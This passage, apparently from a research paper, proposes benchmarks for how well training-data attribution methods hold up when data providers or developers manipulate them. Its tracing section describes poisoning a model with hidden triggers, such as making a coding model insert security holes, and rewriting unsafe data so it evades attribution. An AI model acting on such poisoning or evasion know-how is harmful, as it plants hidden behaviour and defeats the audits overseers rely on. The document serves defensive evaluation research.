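Here $c_{\text{score}}$ is the ordinary compensation share. To get $c_{\text{removal}}$, the tester measures the removal effects by retraining, ranks the examples by these effects instead of the scores, and applies the same payment rule.

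### Splitting a rise in share

In Wang and colleagues' experiment with logistic regression on MNIST, the Outlier Attack raised the provider's share from 0.0098 to 0.0631, a gain of 0.0533. They didn't measure removal effects, so the next figure is hypothetical. Suppose that retraining supports a share of 0.0500 after the attack, and that the honest share of 0.0098 was correct. The gain then splits into two parts:

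$$\underbrace{0.0500 - 0.0098}_{\text{influence gaming: } 0.0402} \;+\; \underbrace{0.0631 - 0.0500}_{\text{distortion: } 0.0131} \;=\; 0.0533$$

If the developer pays out a million dollars, cheating raises the provider's income from \$9,800 to \$63,100. About three quarters of that gain would come from images that really did influence the model more, and one quarter from errors in the scores. If the scores were perfectly accurate, the cheating provider would still receive \$50,000, and the remaining \$13,100 would go to the other providers.

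The honest scores may also contain errors. If the provider's honest share by removal effect was 0.0120 instead of 0.0098, the scores understated it by 0.0022 before the attack. Influence gaming then accounts for 0.0380, and the change in distortion, from −0.0022 to 0.0131, accounts for 0.0153. The total is again 0.0533. A benchmark should therefore measure removal effects on the honest data too. Otherwise, its results will attribute existing errors to the attack or miss some that the attack caused.

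### The cost of retraining

How much retraining this takes depends on whose removal effects the tester measures. Suppose the benchmark compares five attribution methods, with one attack designed for each, and uses ten seeds. Twenty providers supply 11,000 examples. The training data then has seven versions: the honest one, one with random edits, and five manipulated ones.

| Removal effects measured | Models to train |
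|---|---|
| The manipulator's data as a whole | 80 |
| Each provider's data as a whole | 1,410 |
| Each example | About 770,000 |

The first row takes little compute because the model trained without the manipulator's data is the same for all seven versions. For each of the ten seeds, the tester trains eight models: that one and one per version. This shows how much an attack changed the manipulator's real contribution, but not how much it changed the manipulator's share, which also depends on everyone else's contributions.

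The split in the MNIST example needs the last row, because a top-$k$ rule ranks individual examples. This is feasible for logistic regression because each model trains quickly and different seeds give essentially the same solution, so one run per removed example is enough. dattri already includes 5,000 leave-one-out models for each of its two MNIST settings.

For deep networks, measuring the effect of every example takes too much compute and is often pointless because, according to quanda's *How to Assess the Quality of Attributions?*, noise from training dominates such measurements in practice. The tester can instead add up the scores of each provider's examples, divide the money in proportion, and compare the result with a split based on the effect of removing each provider's examples, as in the second row. This replaces the top-$k$ payment rule with a proportional one, so the test is less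 informative about schemes that use top-$k$, but both shares still follow the same rule.

Publishing the trained models would spare later users most of this work. dattri publishes the models for its accuracy tests, 100 per setting, each trained on a random half of the data. Those models can't replace the ones in the table, because they were trained without manipulated data and are used to measure an example's effect when half of the other data is missing. A new attribution method would also need a new attack designed for it, which would add one version of the data and 200 models to the second row.

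Even this takes too much computation for large language models. Jiao and colleagues point out that approximate retraining tests already require hundreds of runs, and they consider scaling them up further infeasible. Using invented facts, as CATT does, could avoid much of the retraining. A tester could let the manipulator edit only documents that don't contain the invented fact. Those documents can't have taught the model the fact, so if they reach the top of the ranking, the cause is mostly distortion. Some of their influence may still be real, because a document can also teach the model how to phrase an answer. Retraining a few models without the edited documents would show how much this matters.

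### Reporting robustness beside faithfulness

Constant scores are useless, but they would do perfectly in most of these tests. If the developer breaks ties at random, a provider with 100 of 11,000 examples gets about 0.9% of the money however it edits them. (It could still earn more by submitting more examples.)

A real method can also give constant scores. Gradient cosine similarity compares only the directions of two gradients, so an example's similarity to itself, its self-influence, is always exactly 1, however the example is edited. The dattri paper notes that, for this reason, the method's self-influence scores can do no better than guessing at finding mislabeled examples.

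A benchmark could combine robustness and faithfulness (how well scores match the effects of removing training data) into one number. The table uses invented figures on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant scores | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Method A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Method B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.18 |

The average ranks the useless method above A. Multiplying the two numbers avoids this but rates A and B equally, even though they suit very different users. A researcher who trusts the data would want A, while a royalty society might not want either.

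A pass threshold is easier to write into a contract. For example, a royalty society could require that no tested attack raise a provider's share by more than one percentage point. But the result depends heavily on which attacks the tester tries. On ResNet-18 with TRAK, the Outlier Attack added 0.81 points and the Shadow Attack added 1.18, so the method would pass if the tester ran only the Outlier Attack and fail if they ran both. A threshold also gives designers no reason to improve a method once it passes.

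It is probably best to report faithfulness and robustness separately, for example by plotting each method on a graph with one measure on each axis. Users can rule out any method that another beats on both, then choose among the rest according to their needs. Pan and Yao's results, which are presented in a similar way, show why this helps. On Tiny ImageNet, the SSAT method had one of the highest accuracies on unaltered images, 59.8%, but only 11.9% under AutoAttack. A buyer who wants a threshold can still set one for robustness, provided the report names the attacks used to measure it.

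### Separate tests for payment, auditing and tracing

Jiang et al. and Jiao et al. both found that no method was best at every task, even without an adversary. A robustness benchmark needs a separate track for each use of the scores, both for this reason and because manipulators' goals differ from one use to another.

| Track | Manipulator | Limits | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Data provider, joint-training participant or developer | Number and size of edits; loss of accuracy | Change in compensation share; targets that reach the top $k$; distortion |
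| Auditing | Developer | Loss of accuracy | Used works that the audit misses; unused works that it flags |
| Tracing | Planter of harmful data | Number of planted examples; the harmful behavior must still work | Missed causes at a fixed false-alarm rate; the model's behavior after cleanup |

In the payment track, the tester should report a separate result for each manipulator. An average over providers and developers would be of little use to a royalty society that already inspects recordings but can't see how a company trains its model. The tester should also try several values of $k$ and report the loss of the worst-hit honest party, since the average loss can be small even when one author loses almost everything.

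For copyright audits, the tester needs works that the developer never trained on. The tester could take forty similar novels, train the model on twenty of them, and let the developer try to hide those twenty without making the model much worse. The auditor then sets the score threshold so that it flags at most one of the unused novels, and the benchmark result is the number of used novels that the threshold misses. For fairness audits, the tester should instead drop or reweight data according to the scores, retrain the model, and check whether it treats the groups more equally.

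In the tracing track, a planted example that no longer affects the model is harmless and easy to hide, so the tester should count an attack only if it still produces the harmful behavior at some minimum rate. That rate might be one in two attempts for a misclassified photo, but one in a hundred could be dangerous enough for a hidden trigger that makes a coding model insert a security hole. The tester should also state how many bad outputs the investigator starts with, because some methods do much better with ten than with one.

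DATE-LM's harder safety task would be a good starting point for this track. An attacker could rewrite the unsafe examples to look more like refusals, or write refusals that score higher than the unsafe examples, and the tester would check that the model still learns the unsafe behavior. If investigators will use the scores to accuse someone, the tester also has to count the innocent providers whose data ranks at the top.
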